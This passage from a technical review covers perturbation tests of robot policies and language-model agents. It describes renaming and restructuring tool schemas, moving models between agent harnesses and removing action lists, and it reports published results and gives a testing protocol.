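| 8 | The policy from four failed starts, with and without one change | A cause, if the change prevents the failures |

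The tester should fix any problem found in the first ten runs before the policy moves the robot. Six runs of a scripted controller are too few to compare success rates precisely, so the controller's path is more useful than its success rate. Before training, Valassakis and colleagues ran scripted controllers in simulation and on the physical robot and compared the paths of the arm and the objects.

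The 30 policy runs have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% in simulation to 70% on the robot, but they will usually miss a drop to 80%. If all 30 runs succeed, a failure rate of 10% is still plausible. The tester also needs a simulated copy of each starting condition to apply Badithela and colleagues' correction.

The copies also help the tester find the cause of the real failures. The tester can sort the 30 starts by whether the policy used the suspect detail in simulation. In the navigation experiment, that would separate trips where the agent slid along a wall from trips where it touched nothing. If the real failures are mostly among the trips with sliding, sliding is probably the cause. The tester should also check that those trips weren't just longer or more cluttered.

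The change tested in the last eight runs should remove one difference between the robot and the simulator. For example, an external tracking system could supply the object's position instead of the robot's camera, to test whether sensing is at fault. These four pairs of runs can reveal only a large effect.

Some policies are too risky to run all 30 times on the physical robot. Valassakis and colleagues left one policy out of the real pushing test because it was too dangerous, and Kadian and colleagues ended any trip after 40 collisions to protect the robot. The tester should set such limits in advance and count a run that reaches one as a failure.

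To compare two policies, developers can instead use the 30 runs to test both from the same 15 starts, alternating which goes first so that wear affects them equally. If developers use any of these results to adjust the simulator or retrain the policy, they need to test the next version from new starts.

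## Renaming and restructuring an agent's tools

A language model receives information about its tools only as text, so a tester can rename a tool without changing what it does. An agent that can buy a shirt with tools named "search" and "click" should do equally well if they are renamed "find" and "press" and their descriptions stay the same. The names are implementation artifacts, and changing them is one of the easiest perturbation tests to run on a language-model agent.

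### Changing only the names

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, called PIPE, for models fine-tuned on *trajectories*. These are recordings of a stronger model completing tasks with the same tools. This training usually raises benchmark scores, but the benchmark normally uses the same tool names as the recordings, so a model that learned which words tend to follow which can get the same score as one that learned what the tools do.

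PIPE puts a translation program between the model and the environment. The program replaces the action names in the instructions and in the environment's replies, and it restores the original names in the model's calls before passing them on. The tasks, the action descriptions and the actions' effects stay the same. Each environment gets two renamed versions. One uses synonyms, such as "grab" for "take", which several reviewers checked for equal meaning. The other uses meaningless symbols (z1, z2 and so on), so the model has to rely on the descriptions. In both versions, a call to an old name returns an error.

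The test covers 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. Scores fell most in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentLM-14b, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which Gu and colleagues count as untrained, went from 46.0 to 56.4 and 50.5, so the new names don't make the shop unusable. But GPT-5-mini held steady with synonyms and fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, which suggests that symbols are hard for some agents whatever their training. AgentLM's starting model would have been a better reference than either GPT model, but the results don't include it.

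The AgentGym experiments do have that comparison, because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models themselves and tested each one before and after. SciWorld is a text-based world in which the agent carries out simple science tasks using 26 actions. These are the scores of Gemma3-12b:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 5.9 |
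| After fine-tuning | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 | 30.8 |

The difference in differences is 30.8 − 5.9, or about 25 points. Fine-tuning raised the score by 46 points with the original names but by only 21 with the new ones, so a little over half of the improvement depended on the names. Because the two starting scores are far apart, it also makes sense to compare odds instead of points, which gives a similar excess of about 27 points. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the 25-point difference is at most about 6.5, even if the four scores are independent.

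Fine-tuned agents often still beat untrained ones after the renaming. In SciWorld and in AgentGym's version of WebShop, all four models scored higher with fine-tuning than without it under both sets of new names, so they had done more than memorise the original ones. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, testing only the original names would have missed a drop in Qwen3-8b's performance under the new ones. Fine-tuning raised its success from 46% to 51% with the original names, but lowered it from 47% to 36.5% with synonyms and from 52% to 37.5% with symbols.

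Many of the other results come from very few tasks. AgentGym's movie and weather environments have 20 tasks each, and its maze and word-guessing games have 25 each, so one task changes the score by 4 or 5 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 55% on the weather tasks means one more failed task. For AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, the paper lists 50 tasks, but every reported score is a multiple of 5, which fits 20 tasks better.

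Gu and colleagues suggest that names matter most when a model has to learn many actions from little data. That fits AgentGym, where WebShop has 3,930 trajectories for two actions and SciWorld has 2,120 for 26. It does not fit AgentBench, where AgentLM-14b lost 57 points on WebShop, which has about 175 trajectories per action, but 5 points on a set of knowledge-graph questions, which has only about 46.

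### The choice of new names

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) repeated the WebShop test on the smaller AgentLM-7B. Renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the model's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. PIPE had renamed the same two actions "query" and "select" and reported a drop from 55.2 to 1.3, so the collapse occurs with more than one pair of synonyms.

Meaningless names gave conflicting results. The same released model scored 75.7 when Tajdini and colleagues replaced the two names with neutral identifiers such as function_01, but 2.4 with PIPE's z1 and z2. The two groups used different code around the model, and the gap evidently comes from something in that code or from the look of the names. A tester who tries only one set of new names could report either severe dependence or almost none.

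A bad synonym can also change the task. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, includes a renaming test that replaces the first word of each tool's name, so "compute_vegetation_mask" becomes "derive_vegetation_mask". The test also replaces "zoom" with "widen", which could suggest zooming out when the agent needs to zoom in. The test is also mild, because it leaves most of each familiar name unchanged.

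Even with good synonyms, the grader may cause some of the drop in score. *ALIAS* (2026) measured how renaming affects models that write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system should behave. A Qwen model's correctness fell by 4.9 percentage points on tasks it had never seen, so it couldn't have been relying on memorized answers. With a grader that checked the specification's behavior instead of its names, the drop was 1.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A PIPE-style test is less exposed to this problem because its wrapper restores the original names before the environment scores anything, but a tester should confirm that the grader never reads the new names.

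### Calls to names that no longer exist

The recordings of failed episodes give more direct evidence than the scores. In one WebShop episode, a fine-tuned agent had to choose filters for a man's dress shirt. It wrote "click", and the environment returned a message that the action was invalid and the right one was "press". The agent wrote "click" again for the next filter. In ALFWorld, an agent kept writing "go to" after repeated messages that the action was now "navigate to".

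Gu and colleagues counted such calls. After fine-tuning, Gemma3-12b called old names an average of 8.3 times per SciWorld task when the new names were synonyms and 11.4 times when they were symbols, up from 0.05 and 0.01 before fine-tuning. The old names no longer appeared in the list of actions, so the model must have learned most of them in training. Each of these calls uses one of a limited number of turns, so an agent can run out of turns even if it eventually adapts.

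The counts can also be high for untrained models. In one database environment, the "tool" is the marker that opens a block of SQL code, and PIPE changes the word "sql" in it to "query". Before fine-tuning on the environment, Gemma3-4b still wrote the old marker 6.9 times per task, and its success rate fell from 9% to 1%. The base model had almost certainly learned this common marker in pretraining, so it is a poor reference agent here.

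### Measuring preference when both names work

Gu and colleagues also propose a measure called *Interface Reliance* (IR). They list two names for every action, the original and a synonym, and both names work. Let oₖ be the number of times the agent uses original names in task k, and sₖ the number of times it uses synonyms. Over K tasks,

IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α))],

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a value above 1 means the agent favors the original names.

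Suppose an agent's counts in three tasks are (9, 0), (5, 1) and (2, 2), with the original names first, and α is 1. The ratios are 10/1, 6/2 and 3/3, or 10, 3 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 30, or about 3.1. Their ordinary average would be 4.7, mostly because of the first task. Long tasks often produce such lopsided counts because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first. The geometric mean keeps those tasks from dominating the result.

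IR depends on α. In the example, IR is 4.1 when α is 0.5 and 2.3 when α is 2. For one AgentLM model in ALFWorld, the published values are 29.8, 15.5 and 8.3 for α at 0.5, 1 and 2. IR is therefore useful for comparing agents at the same α, but a value of 15.5 doesn't mean that the agent used the old names 15.5 times as often.

The test runs twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, because agents may favor whatever comes first. To combine the runs, the paper's main text averages the counts and then applies the formula, while an appendix averages the logarithms from the two runs. If an agent's counts in a task are (9, 0) in one run and (1, 1) in the other, the first method gives a ratio of 4 and the second gives 3.2. Anyone reporting IR should say which method they used.

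IR can be close to 1 even when renaming greatly lowers the agent's score. In WebShop, it was 1.00 for the AgentLM model whose score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 (the IR results label it 13b instead of 14b). IR measures which name the agent prefers when both work, while PIPE measures how well the agent does when only the new name works. An agent that always copied whichever name came first in the list would use both equally over the two runs and get an IR of 1. An agent that made no valid calls would also get an IR of 1, because its ratio in every task would be α/α. The published results don't show whether the agent did either of these in WebShop.

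A high IR can also be harmless. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.7 on a set of Linux tasks, where it preferred the name "bash" to "exec". Without the name "bash", its success rose slightly from 34.0% to 34.7%, and with symbols it reached 43.8%. The fall in success compared with a reference agent is the better measure for detecting substrate dependence. IR and the counts of old names help explain a fall once the tester has found one.

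Both can also help developers decide when to stop training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8b for eight passes over the AgentBench trajectories. On database tasks, the score with original names rose early in training while the scores with new names fell and IR increased. The gap later narrowed on these tasks, but in SciWorld it never closed. A developer who chooses the saved version with the best original score could therefore pick one of the versions most dependent on the original names.

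### Rewriting the whole tool schema

Names are one part of a tool schema. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, also varied how the schema divides actions into tools and how many calls an action takes. They wrote a synthetic environment with 168 actions in 12 domains, such as thermostats, car controls and calendars, and nine operators that rewrite its tools. The table shows what each operator does to a tool that sets a thermostat's zone, mode and temperature:

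| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge | One tool covers many actions, and the action's name becomes an argument |
| Split | Heating, cooling and other modes each get their own tool |
| Nest arguments | The three arguments go inside a single object |
| Rename | The name gets a prefix or becomes an opaque code |
| Strip descriptions | Only the names and argument types remain |
| Reorder arguments | Temperature comes before mode and zone |
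| Transaction | The agent opens a transaction, sets each argument in a separate call, then commits |
| Reference resolution | The agent first looks up a code for the zone, then passes the code |
| Schema discovery | The agent first requests the list of actions and their arguments |

Different settings of these operators produce 31 rewritten schemas, making 32 variants including the original. Nine open-weight models attempted the same 2,748 tasks with every variant, and two closed models attempted them with 13 of the variants. A task counts as a success only if the actions that reach the environment exactly match the required ones. A call that breaks the rules of the current schema returns an error, and the agent can try again.

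A validator checks each variant before any model uses it. It takes the correct sequence of original actions, writes it in the new schema, runs it, and translates the result back. The variant passes only if the recovered actions match the originals. About 50,000 checks found three programming errors before the experiments began and none afterwards. Like a replay between simulators, this check proves that every variant has a correct solution, but not that the solution is equally easy to find.

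Success ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the model and the schema. Merging all of a domain's actions into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models, while splitting tools lowered it only a little. The effect of merging depended on the model and on how the merged tool arranged its arguments. Gemma-4-12B fell from 79% to 0% when the tool listed every action's arguments side by side, but only to 76% when each action had its own group of arguments. The newer Qwen3.5-27B lost 1 point with the first layout and 2 with the second, but 64 with a third that put the arguments of all actions into one shared object. Each of the two closed models scored 32 points higher with its best schema than with its worst.

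Plain renaming had little effect here. Replacing the names with opaque codes cut Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27%, but changed every other model's by at most 3 points. These models had not trained in this environment, so there was no reason to expect them to depend on its names. Their stability supports attributing the large falls in PIPE to fine-tuning. It also means that the other falls measure sensitivity to schema design, which is not enough to show substrate dependence. Some of that sensitivity may come from tool schemas in the models' earlier training.

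A rewrite can easily change two things at once. One variant added a prefix to each tool name, but it also showed the model all 168 tools instead of only those in the relevant domain. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 70%. With all 168 tools and no prefixes, it was 71%, so nearly all of the loss came from the longer list.

### Separating the form of a call from the decision

A model can choose the right action and arguments but write the call in the wrong form. Liu and colleagues measured this by rerunning the variants in a more lenient environment, which executed any malformed call it could interpret.

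With the fully merged tool, the lenient environment raised the success of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 points and that of Qwen3-4B by 38. Merging had lowered their success by 70 and 41 points, so nearly all of the loss came from how the models wrote their calls. They typically used the name of an action, such as "set_thermostat", as if it were still a tool. Unlike the old names in PIPE, these names appeared in the schema as values of an argument, so a model could make this mistake without remembering an earlier interface. The two Qwen3.5 models gained almost nothing from the lenient environment on any variant.

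Leniency sometimes lowered success. Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points worse in the lenient environment when each merged tool covered one class of actions. An error message gives the agent a chance to reconsider, whereas a lenient environment carries out the agent's first attempt, including any mistakes in the arguments.

The chance to recover from an invalid call can matter more than the schema itself. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, this time dropping invalid calls without any error message. On BFCL, a benchmark for tool calling, the fully merged schema lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 67 points, compared with 1 point in the synthetic environment, where it could retry. The tasks differ too, so the missing error messages may not explain the whole difference, but a test should at least match the error handling the agent will have in use.

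### Are the longer procedures the same task?

The transaction, reference and discovery variants all require extra calls, so they are arguably harder tasks. A drop in success on them may therefore be only weak evidence that the agent depends on the original schema.

A rough calculation supports the objection. The average action has 2.4 arguments. In a transaction, each action takes one call to open, 2.4 to set the arguments and one to commit, so the agent needs 4.4 calls where it used to need one. Suppose the agent has the same chance of an error in every call and never recovers from one. Then Qwen3-4B's success rate of 77% with the original tools would fall to 0.77⁴·⁴, or about 32%. It actually fell to 28%. Real errors won't be spread so evenly, but the length of the procedure alone could produce a fall of about this size.

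Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that the required actions and final states are identical and that some models cope easily. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% with transactions and 76% without them, and the models that handled the extra lookup call did at least as well as with the original tools. These results show that a capable agent can manage the longer procedures, but not that the agent under test finds them as easy as the originals, which a perturbation test requires. The longer procedures are better treated as a change of implementation, with a reference agent to measure the added difficulty. Renaming and reordering are closer to pure rewrites, and a merged tool with dozens of optional arguments falls in between.

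### What training repairs

The same study also trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 tasks, either with the original schema alone or with a mixture of seven schemas that included the original. This makes it possible to ask whether training creates dependence and whether variety prevents it. Success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Schema in the test | Untrained | Fine-tuned, original only | Fine-tuned, mixture | Reinforcement learning, original only | Reinforcement learning, mixture |
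|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| Fully merged | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |
| One merged tool per class | 66 | 40 | 66 | 71 | 71 |

The last row contains the clearest case of new dependence. Fine-tuning on the original schema raised success on that schema by 2 points but lowered it by 26 points when each class's tools were merged into one, a difference in differences of 28 points. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks raised success by 5 points on both schemas, so it created no measurable dependence on this feature.

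The mixture, which included the merged, transaction and discovery schemas, repaired all three. Liu and colleagues conclude that training repairs a variant only if the training data include it. In a separate fine-tuning experiment with seven kinds of change, success rose by 14.6 points on the trained changes, by 8.8 on new combinations of them and by 11.2 on a stronger version of one trained change, but fell by 2.4 on new operators. On the four existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture raised scores on the trained variants by an average of 3 points and on the others by 0.3.

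The word "only" is a little too strong for the paper's results. Fine-tuning on transactions alone raised success with the fully merged schema from 37% to 75%, although the training included no merged tools. Learning one strict procedure may have taught the model to read the schema more carefully. Error messages during training also seem to help. After reinforcement learning on transactions, the model reached 49% with schema discovery, which it had not trained on, when the training environment rejected invalid calls, but only 8% when it executed them. Each comparison rests on one or two training runs.

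To get broader protection, Tajdini and colleagues showed the model each task under two interfaces and penalised it for giving equivalent tools different probabilities. On BFCL, this gave two small models average accuracies of 56.1% and 80.7% under interface changes not seen in training, compared with 54.2% and 79.7% after training on the varied interfaces alone. Training of this kind also raised AgentLM-7B's WebShop score from 5.5 to 76.0 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press", but the model still scored zero when "search" and "click" were swapped.

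### A familiar name with a different description

When two tools trade names, each name conflicts with its tool's description, so the test shows whether the model follows the name or the description. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) included this kind of conflict in OpenAgent, a set of tests for agents whose tools change after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. During training, get_adult_cost_by_name returned ticket prices. In the test, it kept its name, but its description restricted it to service fees and forbade its old use. A new tool, fetch_grownup_price_using_name, returned ticket prices instead.

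The model called the forbidden tool at a rate of 1.6% before training, 37.9% after 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and 24.2% after 400 steps. The changed description cut the model's accuracy from 65.6% to 21.1% at 200 steps, and from 29.3% to 20.6% before training, so fine-tuning accounts for about 36 points of the trained model's fall.

Renaming the price tool to a synonym did much less harm. After 800 steps, accuracy was 82.3% with the original name and 78.5% with the synonym, but the conflicting description still cut accuracy by about half. A model can therefore handle a new name but still ignore a description when a familiar name is available. A renaming test alone would have missed most of this reliance on familiar names.

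In the published results for this test, the relative loss of accuracy shrank from 68% at 200 training steps to 54% at 400 and 50% at 800, although Lv and colleagues write that models become less robust as training continues. The 44-point fall at 200 steps is larger than one would expect from the price tool alone, because only about a third of the dataset's questions concern prices. If the test questions have the same mix, the changed tool list must also have lowered accuracy on some questions that don't concern prices.

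Models trained by reinforcement learning called fewer wrong tools and kept more of their accuracy than fine-tuned models. Lv and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning penalises a model for calls that fail, while fine-tuning shows it only successful ones. Reinforcement learning also did better in the results for Qwen3-4B, but it doesn't always help. Tajdini and colleagues found that it widened one small model's gap between original and altered tools from 29.8 to 32.7 points, and narrowed another's from 10.2 to 8.4.

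When altered examples made up 30% of the fine-tuning data, the loss at 800 steps was 4% instead of 50%. The alterations included renaming tools, changing their replies and making tasks impossible. Lv and colleagues generated these examples without reference to the changes in the test, though both the examples and the test included tools renamed with synonyms.

A conflicting description is a harder test than a new name. Programmers sometimes leave an outdated name on a tool whose function has changed, so a deployed agent may well encounter such a conflict, but it could also mislead a careful person. The untrained model's score fell by nearly 9 points, which shows that the conflict itself makes the task harder.

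### A test protocol

A tester who has the model from before and after training can combine these methods as follows.

1. Write a wrapper that translates between new and original names. It has to rewrite the instructions, examples, error messages and the record of earlier calls. Liu and colleagues found that a model copies original names from its own history if the wrapper leaves them there.
2. Replay known correct solutions through the wrapper and check that the original actions and final states come out. Also run the wrapper with the names unchanged, to make sure that it has no effect of its own.
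3. Prepare at least two sets of synonyms and one set of neutral identifiers, and have someone who hasn't seen the original names check that each new name fits its description. As a control change, reorder the tools and keep their names.
4. Run both models on the same tasks in every version, with the turn limit and error messages the agent will have in use. With 200 tasks, an excess fall of about 18 points is reliably detectable even without the benefit of pairing. Smaller effects need more tasks.
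5. Sort the failures. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, distinguish calls that break the schema, valid calls that fail when they run, and valid calls that don't help with the task. Count calls to old names separately. In their small pilot, stricter schemas reduced the first kind of error but not the third, and the model never completed a task.
6. Repeat the renamed versions with old names accepted, and compare the scores.
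7. Give one familiar name a conflicting description and supply the correct tool under a new name.
8. Try merged tools and multi-call procedures last, and report them separately from the renaming results.

Running every structural variant on every task can take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues found that ranking the variants by difficulty on a sample of 100 tasks per variant gave an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the full results, and 36 tasks gave 0.72. Short artificial instructions worked less well than real tasks, especially after training. The model trained on the mixture passed nearly all of the artificial instructions but improved little on the benchmarks' tasks.

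The results of steps 4 to 7 suggest different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The trained model falls much further than the untrained one, makes many calls to old names, and recovers when they work | It chooses suitable actions but can't stop writing the old names |
| It falls much further, makes few calls to old names, and doesn't recover | It needs the familiar names to choose an action |
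| Both models fall by about the same amount | The new names or the wrapper make the task harder |
| It copes with new names but calls the tool whose description forbids it | It follows a familiar name over the description |
| It falls as much when only the order of the tools changes | It is sensitive to changes in general |

If the developers respond by training on varied names, they should hold out one set of names and one kind of structural change for the final test.

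## Moving a language model to another agent harness

A tool schema is only one part of an agent harness. Moving a model to another harness also changes its instructions, what it sees of the earlier conversation and how the model's errors are handled, all at once.

A tester can run a model in two harnesses to show that its score varies with the harness, but any model's score can vary this way. To find out whether training in one harness made the model rely on it, the tester also needs to compare the model with its version from before that training or, if that isn't available, with models trained in other harnesses.

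### One model in several harnesses

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with GPT-5.4 in a minimal harness whose only tool was a command shell. Over ten rounds, other copies of the model studied the recorded attempts and rewrote the harness's prompts, tools, memory and control code. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line jobs, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with the model unchanged. Three harnesses designed by people scored 47.2%, 62.9% and 71.9% in the same comparison.

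The 7-point rise is probably inflated, because the researchers used the same 89 tasks to guide the rewriting and to compute the final score, and they kept the highest-scoring version. If ten versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the highest score would be about 3 points above the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the final harness raised the success rate by only 0.4 points. On the original benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of three other model families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. The improvements carried over to new models better than to new tasks, as one would expect if the rewriting had fitted the harness to the benchmark.

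In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the method using separate sets of tasks from a corrected version of the benchmark: 45 for rewriting the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, success on the 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the rewritten harness. However, they ran fewer rounds than Lin and colleagues and left out an agent that gathers ideas from outside sources. The final test also had too few tasks to rule out a gain of a few percentage points.

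A harness can also change the cost of a run without changing its outcome much. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, success | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, success | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
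| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The largest gap in success, 8 points, amounts to only four tasks, and its confidence interval reaches zero. Reported token use differs by a factor of about 40, but much of this may come from how the harnesses count tokens. A model normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Qwen's total works out to about 26,000 tokens per turn in OpenCode but only about 750 in Goose, which seems too few even for the instructions and tool descriptions. If Goose's total leaves out repeated text, the true ratio is much smaller. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the accounting differs but consider the ratio robust.

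In Cho (2026), *It's Not the Capability*, the word "harness" means only how much structure the prompt has. Six models attempted 24 small file tasks, once with each of three prompts, for 432 runs in total. The prompts already contained all the files, so the models needed no tools to read them. Success rates in percent:

| Model | Short prompt | Four-step process | Six stages with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
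| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma4:e2B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |

There is no steady trend from weak models to strong ones. All 18 of Gemini's failures with the longer prompts were answers in the wrong format, and it still completed every task that involved editing or repairing a single file. Cho suspects that elaborate instructions lead it to explain its work instead of printing only the required data. Its drop therefore reflects output format more than ability to do the tasks. Each task is worth 4.2 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

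The harness can affect the result of a perturbation test. Before asking agents to fix code, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, rewrote it without changing what it does, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming local variables or adding code that never runs. Four models attempted 54 software issues in two harnesses, with 20 runs on the original code and one run on each of 20 rewritten versions. Average success fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

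On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and 5.5 points in OpenCode. MiniMax M2.5 lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5 points). Testing these models in only one harness would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which is more robust in the other. However, a few tasks can account for most of an average drop. Three tasks produced about two thirds of a 6.7-point fall. Some rewrites also put words from the issue description in unused code, which makes the relevant code harder to find for any agent that searches by keyword.

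### Why the results differ

The size of a harness effect depends heavily on which harnesses and models the researchers compare. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software issues. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. But they had picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, and harnesses that ranged from one with no error recovery to one that checks every step. Their claim covers only models of similar ability. Vats and Golev compared three finished products, which presumably all had the basic features, so one would expect smaller differences in success.

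Stronger models also tend to gain less from an elaborate harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares published SWE-bench Verified results and finds that the advantage of complex harnesses over mini-SWE-agent generally shrinks as models improve. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the SWE-agent harness added about 4 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) finds that models with higher average scores tend to vary less across seven harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). This may partly be a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve. Cho's results don't follow the trend, perhaps because a formatting mistake can make a strong model fail as easily as a weak one.

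How much the harness matters also depends on the kind of task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that a model can solve at all. They found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with unstated rules. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could rewrite its own harness during a game. This measures adaptation to one game at a time, not whether a harness works on new games.

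Harness improvements can carry over to new tasks, though. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, built harnesses from recorded failures on training tasks and used them unchanged on unseen tasks. Three frontier models gained an average of 3.5 points. The environments follow strict rules, so the same mistakes recur and a harness can correct them.

### Fit between a model and a harness

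A model may do especially well in its own developer's harness. *Harness-Bench* measures such a fit with an *interaction residual*. If Q(m, h) is the score of model m in harness h, the residual is

I(m, h) = Q(m, h) − (average for m) − (average for h) + (overall average).

The residual is positive if the model and harness do better together than their separate averages would predict. With only two models and two harnesses, the difference in differences used earlier is four times this residual.

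A positive residual doesn't show that training caused the fit. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GLM-5.1 scored 65.5% in the fullest harness, about 2.3 points more than its other results predict, even though the researchers had configured that harness for their own experiment. Developers may also have tuned a harness to suit a finished model, as Lin and colleagues did. The tester should therefore use the version of the harness in which the model trained, because later changes to the harness cannot have influenced the model.

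Outsiders can rarely get the pre-training checkpoint of a commercial model. They can instead compare the commercial model with models trained elsewhere, preferably several with similar scores in the original harness, but those models differ in many other ways. The clearest evidence therefore comes from small open models that researchers train themselves.

### Agents trained with little guidance

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. They used three harnesses:

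- **Sparse:** a one-line description of each tool.
- **Medium:** the same descriptions, plus a list at every step of the tools that would work at that moment.
- **Rich:** full descriptions of when each tool works, the same list, and a note of what the agent is carrying.

The training schema had 13 tools with names such as Go and Take. One test schema renamed the tools and their arguments. Another also merged the tools into five, so that Go became ReceptacleControl with the action "navigate_to". The researchers trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and with GiGPO, which also compares individual steps. Success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

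| Harness and method | Original tools, untrained | Original tools, trained | Merged tools, untrained | Merged tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, GRPO | 7.4 | 55.6 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Medium, GRPO | 16.1 | 76.2 | 26.6 | 63.6 |
| Rich, GRPO | 29.0 | 77.9 | 35.8 | 53.0 |
| Sparse, GiGPO | 7.4 | 81.0 | 13.5 | 33.2 |
| Medium, GiGPO | 16.1 | 83.0 | 26.6 | 37.8 |
| Rich, GiGPO | 29.0 | 86.9 | 35.8 | 69.6 |

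The top row is strong evidence of substrate dependence. The untrained model did slightly better with the merged tools, so they were not harder for it. Training with GRPO in the sparse harness raised success by 48 points with the original tools and lowered it by 11 with the merged ones, a difference in differences of 59 points.

Renaming the tools alone would not have exposed this, because the same trained model still scored 54.3% with new names for the 13 tools. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, had the same training, but renaming cut its success rate from 56.0% to 19.7%.

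Kim and colleagues conclude that training in an informative harness makes agents more robust to changed tools. The smaller model's results fit this conclusion well. With GRPO, it kept about 83% of its training gain under the merged schema in the rich harness, and none in the sparse one. The larger model's results are less consistent. With GiGPO, it kept 27% of its gain in the sparse harness, 17% in the medium one and 58% in the rich one. With GRPO, it kept more of its gain in the medium harness than in the rich one.

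Each agent also kept its harness during the test, and the richer harnesses still supplied useful information, including the names of the new tools at every step. Some of the robustness may therefore come from this help and not from better training. The reported variation between random seeds is very small, which suggests that only the evaluation was repeated with different seeds, not the training. If so, luck in a single training run could explain some of the irregularities.

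With the merged tools, 81% of the recorded calls from the larger model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness were invalid. It wrote calls such as GoTo("countertop 1"), which matched neither the old name nor the new one. A tester who counted only calls to old names, as in the PIPE experiments, would miss such calls.

Kim and colleagues also changed the harness while keeping the tools the same. When they moved the larger GRPO-trained model from the sparse harness to the rich one, its success rate hardly changed (55.6% to 55.4%), while the untrained model's rose from 7.4% to 29.0%. The trained model did not rely on the sparse harness, since its score held steady in the rich one. The difference in differences is still about 22 points, because the trained model did not benefit from the extra information as the untrained model did. Testers should therefore always report the trained model's own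 change alongside the difference in differences.

### Taking away the list of valid actions

A tester can check whether an agent relies on guidance by training it with the guidance and then removing the guidance. Researchers did this in BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. Xi and colleagues (2026) had found that agents trained there often did badly elsewhere. One model's success rate in the WebShop online store fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after BabyAI training. They suspected that the agents depended on the list of valid actions BabyAI shows at every turn.

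The follow-up experiment trained one Qwen2.5-3B model with the list and another with only fixed examples of the action format. Everything else in the training was the same. BabyAI scores out of 100:

| Model | List shown in the test | No list in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3 | 18.8 |
| Trained with the list | 32.1 | 27.3 |
| Trained without the list | 32.3 | 28.1 |

When the list was removed, the model trained with it dropped 4.8 points and the untrained model dropped 8.5. Training had not made the model more dependent on the list. But the test used only 50 games and one training run per condition, so it could miss a moderate effect.

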